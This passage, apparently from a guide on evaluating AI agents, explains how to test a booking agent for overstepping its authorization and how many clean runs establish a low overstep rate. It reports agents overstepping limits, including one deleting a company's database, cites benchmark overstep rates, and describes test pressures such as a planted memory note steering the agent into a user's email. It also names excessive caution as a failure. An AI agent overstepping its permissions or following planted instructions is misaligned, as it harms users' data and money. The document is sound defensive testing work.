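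An agent that rarely oversteps can still do serious harm. PocketOS lost its database in a single run. The rates are most useful for comparing setups that differ in only one way, such as two models in the same harness, or one agent before and after a new instruction. Even then, the result may not hold in other setups. In AuthorizationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

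### A procedure for testing Anna's agent

A published benchmark can help a designer choose a model, but the designer still has to test the actual product on the tasks its users will give it. For bookings like Anna's, the steps could be:

1. Write down what the agent may do, what it must ask about and what it must leave alone. Have two people classify the doubtful actions separately, and rewrite any task on which they disagree.
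2. Build fake versions of the rail site, mailbox, calendar, wallet and printer, and put an old token where the agent could find it. Cut the test off from the real internet and monitor the runs as they happen.
3. Send a script down the permitted route and another down each forbidden route. Both must work, and the log must show every forbidden action.
4. Add one pressure at a time. The calendar might sign Anna out, the standard tickets might sell out, or an old note in the agent's memory might tell it to look for meeting times in her email. Keep a version of the task that is identical except for the pressure.
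5. Test three wordings of the request: Anna's own, one that states the limits, and one that permits the doubtful action. An agent that won't open the email with the ticket after Anna has told it to is too cautious.
6. Let a simulated Anna answer questions, and count the unnecessary ones. Otherwise an agent that asks about everything will get a perfect score. Repeat some of the tasks with real people, who may agree to things that the simulated Anna would refuse.
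7. Run the tasks with the harness's limits off, to measure the model, and then with them on, to measure the product. Count blocked attempts separately from actions that succeeded.
8. Sort the runs into four groups, according to whether the agent finished and whether it overstepped, and publish all four figures.
9. Have a person check some of the verdicts, including runs that the judge passed as clean. Checking only the flagged runs would reveal false alarms but never a miss.

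The designer should repeat the test whenever the model, the harness or its instructions change.

### How many runs are enough

Twenty clean runs may feel reassuring, but an agent that oversteps one time in twenty has about a 36% chance of producing them. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the tester needs enough clean runs to make that chance 5% or less when *p* is 1%:

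0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That means 299 runs, or about 300. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the rate.

| Rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers apply only if no run fails. A tester who wants to allow one overstep and still show a rate below 1% needs 473 runs, and should choose that number before starting. Adding runs after a failure until the total looks acceptable would overstate the confidence.

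The runs also have to be independent, and repeats of one task are not independent evidence about other tasks. In Cao and colleagues' benchmark, each of the three models that overstepped most did so in about 83% to 86% of its attempts at the tasks where it overstepped at least once. If repeats always gave the same result, running 30 tasks ten times each would provide only as much evidence as 30 runs, and finding no overstepping would rule out only overstepping rates above about 9.5%. Writing 300 different tasks is better than running 30 tasks ten times each, although a few repeats will show how consistent the agent is.

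Errors by the judge weaken the result further. If it catches only half of the overstepping, 299 runs that it passes as clean show only that the rate is below 2%, not below 1%. The figure also applies only to the mix of tasks in the test, so 299 clean train bookings don't show how the agent would handle a hotel booking.

If a product makes a million bookings a month, even a 0.1% rate of overstepping would mean 1,000 cases a month. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million clean test runs, which few testers could build or judge. So where a single failure would be serious, such as an unlimited payment or the deletion of a family's only photos, the designer should block the action in software and test the block.
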